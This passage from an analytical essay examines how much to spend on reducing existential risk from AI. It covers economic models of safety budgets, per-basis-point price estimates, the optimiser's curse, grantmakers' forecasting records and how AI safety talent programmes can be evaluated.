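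Jones says in his slides that it is "straightforward" to justify spending a third of 1% of US GDP, or $100 billion. Spending that much each year for ten years would be worth the cost if it lowered extinction risk by at least about 0.03 percentage points. It would lower the risk by 0.01 points at Jones's baseline effectiveness, and by 0.25 points at the effectiveness Shulman and Thornley assume.

The table shows how much the result depends on the amount of spending needed to halve the removable part of the risk. It varies only that amount, keeping Jones's other baseline inputs and matching the units.

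| Sum that halves the removable risk | Best yearly spending for ten years | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $31 trillion (Jones's baseline) | Nothing | 1% |
| $3.1 trillion | $630 billion | 0.62% |
| $310 billion | $170 billion | 0.51% |
| $31 billion | $27 billion | 0.50% |

The best budget is zero when spending hardly reduces risk, and fairly small when spending reduces it very effectively, because a modest sum then removes nearly all the removable risk. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best spending on information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, a limit that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to the control of AI agents. In Jones's baseline, the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP, so the limit is about 22% of one year's GDP, or 2.2% a year for ten years, which is about a seventh of Jones's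 15.8% a year.

Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Jones may well be right, because society has spent so little that the first billions could work far better than the average dollar in a programme costing a year's GDP. But that is a judgement about how effective the spending would be, which his model takes as given. A reader of a post called *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold) similarly complained that its summary left out how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and added that many people in the field accuse one another of making the risk worse.

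A society can also reduce the risk by slowing AI development. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect the pace of development, which Jones's model takes as fixed. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, which summarizes another economic model, a typical person would spend massively on safety and in some cases would prefer that nobody developed transformative AI at all. An extension of Jones's earlier work, *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, weighs a six-month pause against the growth it would delay. The pause was worthwhile under some assumptions about the value of extra income if it cut the yearly risk by a tenth, and under fewer if it cut the risk by a twentieth.

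### When effectiveness is uncertain

Jones's simulations vary how much spending reduces risk, but each run finds the best budget for a society that already knows how effective its spending will be. Averaging those budgets doesn't give the best budget for a society that has to decide without knowing this.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the removable risk represents an expected loss of $100 billion. There is a one in four chance that safety spending works, meaning that each $20 billion halves the remaining loss. Otherwise it achieves nothing. A society should spend $36 billion if it knows that spending works and nothing if it knows that it doesn't. If it can't find out which is true, it should spend nothing, rather than the probability-weighted average of $9 billion, because even the first billion would prevent an expected loss of only about $850 million. Learning whether spending works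 before deciding how much to spend would be worth almost $9 billion. Low confidence in safety research can therefore be a reason to pay for evidence about whether it works, even when paying for more of the research isn't yet justified.

Two papers by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examine the same uncertainty inside an AI company. The company divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. The monthly chance of permanently losing control of AI, called the hazard, rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

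He therefore asks what a regulator can promise without knowing it. The regulator wants to keep the hazard below about 5% a month and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival doesn't catch up. In Gan's scenario, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the limit without new safety knowledge. If all computing power went to safety research, the hazard would halve every 2.9 months and reach the limit in 17.2 months, within the 30 months the deadline allows. But if research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule could meet both goals.

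Gan proposes doing a year of safety research first and then developing the models at the original pace, which keeps both promises as long as the research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. A regulator who knew that the research was as productive as assumed could keep the same promises with 7.5 months of it, and customers would lose 4.1%. Better evidence about productivity would therefore cut customers' losses by more than half.

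These figures are illustrative because they rest on the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which thought that a regime of strict safety assessments would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated the regime as a one-year delay and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to reduce the risk that much. The model's productivity rate is therefore derived from the group's belief, but lower productivity leads to a longer delay in the model whatever the exact rate.

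The second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), asks who should give up computing power for safety research. If customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the dangerous period, a 75% risk falls to 51%, and a 25% risk falls to 14%. Customers should provide the extra computing power if they can later use what capability research frees when it ends. Otherwise, capability research should give up some of its own.

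The second paper's findings on uncertainty are more encouraging. Among the rules Gan tested, a fixed division of computing power chosen in advance did almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge of how safety research works. This did not hold for safety work that also makes models more capable, because such work changes each rule's drawbacks as well as its benefits. A funder of such work therefore needs to know how much it speeds up AI development, as well as how much safer it makes the resulting models.

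### From a national budget to a single grant

Even a sound case for spending $100 billion a year would not show that the mathematicians' institute should get $10 million. The case for a national budget depends on the combined effect of many projects, and those projects can make one another less useful. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a pathogen that has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and an early-warning network would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but whichever is added second would remove only a quarter of a point.

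A large ideal budget doesn't mean that each grant does a lot of good, either. In the table above, the ideal budget is $630 billion a year when halving the removable risk costs $3.1 trillion and $27 billion a year when it costs $31 billion, but the first dollar does 100 times as much good in the second case.

Suppose each dollar given to the institute reduces risk as much as the first dollar in Jones's baseline. Its $10 million would save about nine lives worldwide in expectation, at $1.1 million each. A government that valued every life in the world at $10 million would approve the grant, but one that counted only American lives would refuse, because each would cost about $26 million to save. The donor who would pay at most $5,000 per life saved would also refuse. If $31 billion were enough to halve the removable risk, the cost per life would fall to about $1,100, and all three would approve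 the grant.

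## Estimates of what a grant buys in reduced risk

The economic models assume a figure for how much a dollar lowers the risk, which is what a funder deciding on a grant most needs to know. A few analysts have tried to estimate it directly, as the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026) is one of the fullest attempts. SoGive, which assesses charities for donors, commissioned the work a few years before he published it, and some of its inputs date from then.

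### Three prices for a basis point

Sempere first looks for a price so low that any funder should accept it. Suppose everyone who gives money to reduce existential risk could spend all of it and bring the risk to zero. They should take that deal, so they should be willing to pay at least its average price. He puts the money at $3–15 billion and the risk at 7–30% over roughly the next hundred years. Removing a 15% risk with $7 billion, for example, would cost about $4.7 million per basis point (0.01 percentage points). His average over the whole range is $5.4 million, and he thinks funders should be eager to back anything that cheap. This threshold rises with the money available, and donors now have far more. With $30 billion and the same 15% risk, it would be $20 million.

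Sempere sets an upper limit on the price of reducing risk by imagining the largest project humanity could mount against a threat less obvious than an approaching asteroid. It would employ 10–100 million people at $20,000–200,000 a year for 5–50 years and cut the risk from 100% to zero. For example, 30 million people at $60,000 a year for 16 years would cost about $29 trillion, or $2.9 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. His central estimate is about $3 billion per basis point, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion, and he would reject any grant that costs more. He admits that a small group of donors who care more than most people about the distant future could reasonably pay more than humanity as a whole would. The estimate also depends on catastrophe being certain without the project. If the same effort were needed to remove a 10% risk, each basis point would cost ten times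 as much.

The two thresholds are more than 500 times apart, so many grants will fall between them. For those, Sempere suggests a comparison with technical AI safety research, which a donor can usually fund instead, for example through MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. He estimates the cost of reducing risk through such research from the record of the whole AI safety community. He assumes that the community has 300 to 10,000 people, who cost $70,000–150,000 a year each and have worked for three to seven years on average. He guesses that they have lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. With values near the middle of these ranges, 3,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years cost $1.5 billion. If they lowered risk by 0.5 percentage points, or 50 basis points, each basis point cost $30 million. Sempere's median estimate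 is $27 million per basis point, and his range runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion.

Most of that range comes from the guess about how much risk the community has removed, which spans a factor of 200. Sempere made this guess by excluding figures that seemed unreasonable to him. He thought the effect was more than negligible but definitely less than five percentage points, and settled on two percentage points as the upper limit. SoGive's editors suspected the true figure could be higher.

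The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. Sempere's mean price is $94 billion per basis point because he allows a small chance that the community achieved almost nothing, and dividing its cost by almost nothing gives an enormous price. A funder with a fixed budget should instead average the risk removed per million dollars. Sempere's figures give an average of 0.136 basis points, equivalent to a price of about $7.4 million per basis point. This lower price depends just as heavily on the optimistic cases, in which a small and cheap community has removed a lot of risk.

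Sempere counts only the community's benefits, although he isn't sure that its overall effect has been good. People in and around it helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the community lowered the risk by 50 basis points and a 30% chance that it raised it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 20 basis points, and the price rises from $30 million to $75 million. If the two chances were equal, the expected reduction would be zero, however much was spent this way.

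The $30 million is also an average, and the next basis point probably costs more. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures how much a career reduces risk, using a unit called a microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, or a hundredth of a basis point. In one of its models, the risk removed grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers. If the first 3,000 researchers followed that curve, the next one would remove about an eighth as much risk as the average one, and the cost of a basis point would rise from $30 million to about $240 million.

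The post's results are more optimistic. In its three models, a career reduces risk by 10, 49 or 286 microdooms on average. If a career costs $3 million, a basis point costs about $30 million, $6 million or $1 million, respectively. The 286 figure assumes that 350 people have already lowered the risk by ten percentage points, five times the most that Sempere considered possible. All three models start from a guess about how much the whole field has reduced or could reduce the risk, and divide it among the people in the field.

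### What a basis point is worth

Sempere thinks people who fund work on existential risk often confuse value with price and end up paying too much. Good headphones, for example, were worth at least $6,000 to him by his own estimate, but he could buy an excellent pair for under $500. Reducing extinction risk by a basis point prevents 800,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. A donor who can save a life elsewhere for $5,000 should value that reduction at $4 billion, and a government that valued every life in the world at $10 million should value it at $8 trillion. But neither should pay $1 billion for it when they can buy the same reduction elsewhere for $30 million.

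Linch Zhang (2021), in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%*, asked members of the effective altruism movement how much it should pay to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and received answers of both kinds. One person estimated what the reduction is worth by multiplying $5,000 by 0.01% of 7 billion lives, and got $3.5 billion. Sempere estimated its worth by also counting future generations, discounted at 5% a year, and got $70 billion.

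Zhang's own answer described what the movement should pay, given what else the money could buy. Zhang was comfortable with about $100 million if the estimate of the reduction was solid, and leaned towards paying $300 million for a grant that could not wait. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned against funding the work itself but thought funding research or providing seed money might make sense. Zhang worked backwards from one unnamed project that people had recently come to think worth funding, then adjusted for bias and for money that might arrive later. In 2022 Zhang called the figures off-the-cuff and worried that others would build on them. Sempere mentions an unpublished set of prices that starts from Zhang's.

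Another estimate, $34–340 million, came from assuming that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports AI safety, are 10–100 times as cost-effective as global health grants. The person who offered the estimate called this the wrong method. A funder can't use the estimate to find out whether AI safety grants are better than global health grants, because it is based on the assumption that they are.

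The highest published price is $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave this estimate in an interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). According to the discussion under Zhang's question, it concerned research to speed up responses to new pathogens, which could absorb a lot of money. Open Philanthropy considered the estimate conservative and expected AI safety work to be more cost-effective, so $20 billion should not be read as its price for AI safety.

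Rethink Priorities, a research group, has built a model for comparing charitable causes. Under its default settings, spending $8–20 billion lowers existential risk by 0.6 percentage points, with some chance of raising it instead. Sempere converts this into $1.6–4 million per basis point, but 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the correct figure is $133–333 million. The settings illustrate how the model works and are weak evidence of how much risk reduction money buys.

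The table lists these figures in order, along with the cost per life saved among people now alive, which is each figure divided by 800,000. This assumes that the catastrophe is extinction.

| Figure | What it describes | Per basis point | Per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere's lower threshold | A price any funder should accept | $5.4 million | $7 |
| Sempere's median for the AI safety community | Average cost so far | $27 million | $33 |
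| Rethink Priorities' default settings | An illustrative price | $133–333 million | $170–420 |
| Zhang's range | What the movement should pay | $100 million–$1 billion | $125–1,250 |
| Sempere's upper threshold | A price nobody should exceed | $3 billion | $3,750 |
| $5,000 a life, 8 billion lives | What a basis point is worth to a donor | $4 billion | $5,000 |
| Cotra's account | A conservative price for pathogen research | $20 billion | $25,000 |

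Every estimate except Cotra's is below $5,000 per life saved. But most of these people knew one another's work, several had the same few projects in mind, and none had measured a reduction in risk, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Working backwards from $5,000 a life

A donor who distrusts all these prices can instead calculate how much a grant would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. At $5,000 a life, the $10 million for the mathematicians' institute could save 2,000 people if spent elsewhere. With 8 billion people alive, the grant would save as many on average if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in four million.

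That seems a modest requirement even to someone who doubts that AI is very dangerous. The tournament's median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the institute would have to remove only one part in 15,000 of that chance.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a grant is good, because a bad grant can pass almost as easily. A grantmaker who thinks a project might help a little could estimate that it reduces risk by one in a million or one in a hundred thousand, and no observation would show that the right number was one in a billion. If a fifth of the proposals a funder receives are good, and all of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones pass, then learning that a proposal has passed raises the chance that it is good from 20% to only 20.8%.

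The journalist Dylan Matthews raised a more extreme version of this difficulty with arguments that multiply a tiny probability by 10^54 future lives. He doubted that anyone could distinguish between probabilities with dozens of zeros after the decimal point. In Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Scott Alexander agreed that such arguments are philosophically shaky, but said that people worried about AI risk seldom use them. The break-even test is less vulnerable to the objection because it counts only people alive today. But it still requires distinguishing a probability of one in four million from one in forty million, which the methods described so far can't do for a single grant.

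The test also ignores any harm the grant might do. Suppose the institute has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, four times what the test requires, but companies also use its theorems to build dangerous systems sooner, which has a 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. The net benefit is then one in ten million, which is less than the test requires, so the grant fails. A funder using the test therefore has to estimate the difference between two tiny probabilities, and may not even know whether it is positive or negative.

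Even a grant that really passes the test may be a poor choice. If other AI safety work buys a basis point of risk reduction for $30 million, the institute's $10 million could buy a third of a basis point, which is 133 times what the test requires. Spending the money on a project that only just breaks even would then achieve less than 1% as much.

A funder learns more when a grant fails the test than when it passes, because a grant that cannot reach one in four million even on generous assumptions is clearly a bad use of money for this donor. The test is also harder to pass by guesswork when a funder applies it to a large budget. To pass, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 would have to lower the probability of extinction by one in 40,000, or about 1/150 of the superforecasters' estimate. It is easier to debate whether dozens of organisations could do that in a year than whether one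 institute could remove one part in 15,000 of that estimate.

### The optimiser's curse

Funders usually compare many proposals and choose those with the highest estimates, which tend to be too high. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. It occurs even when each estimate, taken alone, is as likely to be too low as too high.

Suppose ten proposals would each reduce risk at a cost of $300 million per basis point, but the estimates of that cost are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. (More exactly, the errors follow a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, with a standard deviation of one.) The best-looking proposal will typically appear to cost under $9 million per basis point, which makes it look 35 times better than it is. With a hundred proposals, the best-looking one will typically appear to cost less than $1 million. A funder who evaluates more proposals will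 therefore tend to find lower estimates, even if none of the proposals is better.

The optimizer's curse also affects grantmakers who refuse to write the numbers down. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that a grantmaker who chooses a group by comparing how they feel about each one is still picking the highest of several uncertain judgements.

The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would have believed about such a proposal before seeing the estimate. If both follow bell curves, the corrected figure is an average of the two, each weighted by one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation), so a rough estimate counts for less than a precise one.

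The institute's grant illustrates the correction, using invented numbers. The funder believes that a typical proposal buys a basis point for $300 million, and that real proposals differ from this by a standard deviation of half a power of ten, or a factor of about three. The institute's estimate is $3 million, 100 times better than typical, but its error has a standard deviation of a full power of ten. The weights are 1/0.25 = 4 for the prior and 1/1 = 1 for the estimate, so the funder should move only a fifth of the way from the prior to the estimate. A fifth of two powers of ten is 0.4, and 10^0.4 is about 2.5, so the corrected estimate is about $120 million per basis point, 2.5 times better than typical.

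Suppose a second proposal, to audit AI companies' security, comes with an estimate of $60 million and an error of only a quarter of a power of ten. The weights are 4 and 16, and the corrected price is about $83 million. The institute looked 20 times better than the audits before the correction and looks worse after it. If both estimates had been equally rough, the correction would have changed both prices but not their order. The correction is most useful when a funder compares well-supported estimates with speculative ones, or compares an estimate with a fixed bar.

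### Karnofsky's argument and the replies

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities that save lives cheaply, and later ran Open Philanthropy. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he criticises donors who rank charities by rough calculations without adjusting for the strength of the evidence. If someone could certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guessed wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, the research would rank higher. A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars would rank above one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Charities would also have a reason to advertise high estimates and hide the details, since donors would not penalise them for weak evidence.

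Karnofsky then considers estimates whose error grows with the size of the claim. He measures an action's value in standard deviations of what ordinary actions achieve, and assumes that the prior has a mean of zero. If an estimate of X has an error with a standard deviation of X, the corrected value is X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 1 is corrected to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. Above 1, a larger estimate therefore justifies less funding.

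That result depends on the shape of the distributions. Bell curves on an ordinary scale make extraordinary successes almost impossible, while research funders usually expect a few of their grants to do most of the good. Karnofsky notes that his analysis also works with powers of ten, as in the example of the institute. On that scale, if the error stays at a factor of ten, the correction is still severe, but larger claims still rank higher. A proposal claimed to be 10,000 times better than typical is estimated to be 6.3 times better, compared with 2.5 times for one claimed to be 100 times better.

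The correction also needs a prior, which Karnofsky admits is hard to justify. A deworming charity could be grouped with other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general, and nobody knows the average for any of these groups. The problem is worse for AI safety, because nobody has measured how much risk even one grant removed. If the funder in the earlier example thought that proposals really differ by a factor of ten instead of three, the institute's corrected price would fall from $120 million to $30 million, making it a better choice than the audits.

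*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* is a long reply to Karnofsky. He responded that he agreed with its title, that a possible vast gain neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one, and that he didn't believe priors rule out very high estimates. The two sides are therefore closer than the titles of their posts imply. A funder has no reason to shrink the number of people who would die in an extinction, because that estimate isn't noisy. But Karnofsky's argument applies fully to the share of the risk that an institute would remove, which is a very noisy estimate.

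In principle, a proper expected value already includes everything the funder knows, so a defender of explicit estimates can also object that correcting it again would count the same doubts twice. But an analyst who multiplies five guesses has seldom asked how often such products turn out to be right, so the result usually still needs correcting. One reader of *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* cited Karnofsky's post and noted that he was writing about global health, where charities get much faster and clearer feedback on their work. If rough estimates are unreliable there, estimates for AI safety need a larger correction.

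### The claim that outside donors can do 2–5 times better

A donor can ask a larger funder for advice instead of estimating a price. Coefficient Giving claims it can recommend grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. This ratio doesn't give the price of reducing risk through either. If the marginal funding costs $300 million per basis point of risk reduction, the recommended grants would cost $60–150 million per basis point. If it costs $3 billion, they would cost $600 million to $1.5 billion.

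Some of Coefficient Giving's reasons support the ratio better than others. An outside dollar that allows Good Ventures to give another does not by itself double the donor's impact, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on its marginal grant. If the grantee does only as much good per dollar as that marginal grant, the donor adds one dollar's worth of good, and moving Good Ventures' dollar adds nothing. If the grantee does three times as much, the donor adds five dollars' worth, three directly and two by moving Good Ventures' dollar. Matching can therefore produce the 2–5 range only if grantees do 1.5–3 times as much good per dollar as the marginal grant.

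Coefficient Giving also argues that the whole field is underfunded, but that can't explain the ratio, because it would make Good Ventures' marginal grant more valuable too. A better reason is that independent funders can correct Coefficient Giving's mistakes. Coefficient Giving says it was slow to recognise that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that research. But donors who follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations are less likely to correct its mistakes than donors who do their own research.

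Whether a good group that is short of money is a good opportunity depends on why it is short. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post by one of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, a reader named five AI safety organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why they still had room for it. The grantmaker replied that some groups are seeking other donors, whose money is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's, and that others are waiting for someone to have time to investigate them. An outside donor could do unusually well by funding either kind. But some groups could use more money only on work that falls below Coefficient Giving's bar. Funding that work would do less good than Good Ventures' marginal grant, and a donor who knows only that a group is short of money cannot tell which of these reasons applies.

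Donors could check the ratio more easily if they knew the bar grants must clear. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives the bar for global health and wellbeing. A grant must do as much good per dollar as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or save a year of healthy life for every $100. Coefficient Giving halved the bar in July because it expects much more money to be available in future. It gives no comparable figure for AI. Its September update refers to grants "clearly above our bar", and the grantmaker's reply mentions a bar for return on investment, but neither gives a number.

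An outsider can work out what the health bar would imply for AI. If the 8 billion people now alive have an average of 40 healthy years left, reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would save an expected 32 million healthy years. At $100 per healthy year, a grant could cost up to $3.2 billion per basis point and still pass. This implied limit doubled from $1.6 billion in July, when the bar rose from $50 to $100, although nothing about AI safety work had changed.

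If Coefficient Giving had equalised marginal returns across its funds, and counted only people now alive, its marginal AI grant would cost about $3.2 billion per basis point of risk reduced. That is more than 100 times Sempere's median estimate for the AI safety community. Counting future generations would raise the figure. Its real marginal grants may well be much cheaper, because it is short of staff. The grantmaker says that when it hires one person fewer, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

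## What grantmakers' own predictions and past grants show

Coefficient Giving states no figure for how much an AI grant has to reduce risk, but its staff often write down smaller predictions when they recommend a grant. For example, they might give a 60% chance that a grantee will hire analysts within three months. The deadlines for many of these predictions have passed. A good record on them would be some reason to trust the staff's judgement about r, the share of the risk that a grant removes, if both kinds of judgement use the same skill.

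### How well the staff predict

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviewed predictions by staff at the funder then called Open Philanthropy. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. They had scored 743 of those as true or false, and about half had come true. The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who only ever said 68% or 32% would score about the same.

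The staff were fairly well calibrated, except when they felt almost certain. They gave eight events more than a 90% chance, and only slightly more than half of these, about five, happened. Eight is a small sample, but if each event had really had a 95% chance, five or fewer would have happened less than 1% of the time.

Prieto's figures imply that perfect calibration would have improved the score only slightly, lowering it to about 0.213. The staff mostly lacked resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. They made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Improving resolution would probably require researching each one, which Prieto doubts would be worth the time.

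Only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead. These were about as accurate as the short-range ones, probably because staff avoided long-range questions that seemed hard. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and could score unclear cases in their own favor. The predictions also covered all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including vaccine trials and hen welfare, so the score is weak evidence of how well staff predict AI safety outcomes. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a later review.

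GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* reports a similar pattern for global health. Of 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, 198 had resolved. Events that GiveWell's researchers considered unlikely happened slightly more often than they expected, and events they considered likely happened slightly less often. For instance, among forecasts of 10–20%, the average was 17%, but 25% of the events happened.

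The researchers and the organisations they fund were also often too optimistic about how long things would take. In January 2022 GiveWell gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would estimate a chlorine dispenser programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. When April came, it had too little new data to update the estimate. A similar delay could make an AI safety grant useless if the safety method it funds arrives after the dangerous system does.

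### Why a milestone says little about risk

Some of Open Philanthropy's predictions were about later opinions of its grants. One gave an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant, and another a 75% chance that a trusted expert would call the grantee's work "very good". Others were about staff numbers or offices. Even if all of these predictions proved correct, they would not show whether the work makes a catastrophe less likely.

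The mathematicians' institute might promise to recruit ten mathematicians in two years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of such institutes do useful work, and that 80% of the useful ones and 70% of the useless ones meet this target. If the institute meets the target, the chance that it is useful rises from 20% to 22%. If it misses, the chance falls to 14%. The institute needs to recruit people to do its work, but it can recruit excellent people and give them the wrong problem.

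A better milestone is one that useless projects seldom reach. For example, the funder could predict that an AI company will use one of the institute's theorems to find a fault in a model, and that engineers outside the institute will confirm that existing methods had missed the fault. This may take five years, which is longer than the period covered by most of the predictions Open Philanthropy's staff chose to make.

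GiveWell can follow its grants further towards the outcome it cares about. It reviews some of them two or three years later, and found that one programme had saved around 8,000 lives and was about twice as cost-effective as first estimated. The programme had reached about twice as many children as expected, at about half the cost per child. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), Alex Cohen of GiveWell concludes that its estimates are "pretty noisy". The reviews can also be wrong. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* discloses an error that staff found 12 days after publication. AI safety grantmakers can't count the catastrophes they prevent the way these programmes can count the children they reach, so an estimate within a factor of two would be very accurate by their standards.

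### The successes that funders cite

Funders can still ask whether a past grant produced something useful that would not otherwise exist. Coefficient Giving lists several successes, and the case that the grant caused the success is stronger for some than for others.

It paid for Cybench, a test of hacking ability developed under Percy Liang at Stanford, and supported LAB-Bench, which tests biological knowledge and skills. Testers run such tests on new models before release, and government AI institutes have adopted them, which shows that experts found them useful. But assessing dangerous models is these institutes' job, so without the grants they would probably have used another test or built their own. The grants therefore gave them somewhat better tests than the next best ones, and perhaps made them available sooner. A test also reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result, for example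 by delaying a release. The most persuasive evidence would be a case where Cybench revealed a danger that other tests had missed and the company then changed its plans.

The grants to Epoch AI probably have a higher counterfactual share, because companies have little commercial reason to publish data on AI trends. The share may be lower for Theorem, which makes tools for proving that AI-written code is correct. Theorem began as a research nonprofit and is now a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator. That backing suggests that the work is promising, but also that investors might have funded it from the beginning.

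Influence on policy is harder to assess. The British government has cited Epoch's work, and institutions such as the UK AI Security Institute now do research on controlling AI systems of the kind that Redwood pioneered. But a citation doesn't show that an official would have decided differently without the work. Laws also usually have many supporters. If a think tank raises a law's chance of passing from 30% to 35% and the law passes, the think tank deserves credit for about a seventh of the law's benefit, though it will probably claim a larger share in its annual report.

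Coefficient Giving also cites MATS, a mentoring programme for early-career researchers, which reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Such figures usually come from surveys, and people with good news are more likely to reply. If 46 out of 100 alumni reply and 37 of them work in the field, the survey result is 80%. But if only half of the 54 who don't reply work in the field, the true figure is 64%. MATS warns that its 2025 survey of 123 alumni attracted the more engaged and successful ones, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

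Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, examined what 17 such programmes publish about their results. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none compared its participants with similar people who had not taken part. MATS, among the most transparent, reported that 46% of alumni had answered an earlier survey and that 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that people willing to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

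She separates two questions that a placement rate doesn't answer: whether the person would have found such a job without the programme, and whether the employer would have found someone equally good. Suppose 80 of 100 alumni work in AI safety, but 60 of them would have done so anyway. The programme has then brought in 20 people. If employers could have filled half of those 20 jobs just as well, the field has gained the equivalent of only ten researchers from 80 placements. Junior researchers may not be in short supply anyway. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, and a view that the field mainly lacks senior mentors, managers and grantmakers.

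Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster. That is a benefit if dangerous systems are close. If the 60 people who would have entered anyway each arrive six months earlier, the field gains 30 years of work, compared with 50 from ten additional researchers over five years. Alumni report some acceleration. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 14% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six. However, these are participants' guesses about what would have happened without MATS, and some will overstate its effect out of gratitude.

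### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

Many programmes already have the data to answer this better. Suppose a programme scores its applicants out of 100 and admits everyone above 80. Applicants who score 81 are probably much like those who score 79, so if far more of the first group work in AI safety two years later, the programme is the likely reason. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, lets a funder estimate the effect without turning away anyone the programme would have admitted.

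The comparison works only if scores near the cut-off are a poor guide to ability, and some evidence suggests they are. MATS (2026) found that information in applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who assessed 60 junior researchers. The two who went on to do best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

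None of the 17 programmes has published such a comparison. Among studies of the movement, the closest that Thomas-Walters found surveyed attendees of effective altruism conferences but did not use the admissions cut-off. Research funders outside AI offer better examples. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared 561 junior scientists who had narrowly won a standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 623 who had narrowly missed. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. The two groups had been alike on every measure the researchers checked, including publications, citations and the reputation of their universities.

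Scientists who narrowly missed a grant had an extra 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years, so winning did keep some people in the field. But those who missed and stayed published as many papers as the winners, and their papers were cited more. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Part of this gap could arise because the weaker scientists gave up. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until the same share of each group remained, and the near misses still did better.

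A more recent British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026), also found that early funding had little effect on research output. It followed 814 finalists in an early-career competition run by the Medical Research Council, using statistical weighting instead of a cut-off to make winners and losers comparable. Winners later raised more research money, but overall they did not publish more or attract more citations. Women who won, however, were cited more than women who lost.

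Raising more money is therefore a weak sign that an earlier grant worked. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a competition in which people just above the threshold later accumulated more than twice as much funding as people just below it. Those above it had more resources for writing applications, and some of those below it stopped applying. An AI safety funder that counts a grantee's success with other donors as evidence of good work may be measuring how its own grant affected the grantee's reputation.

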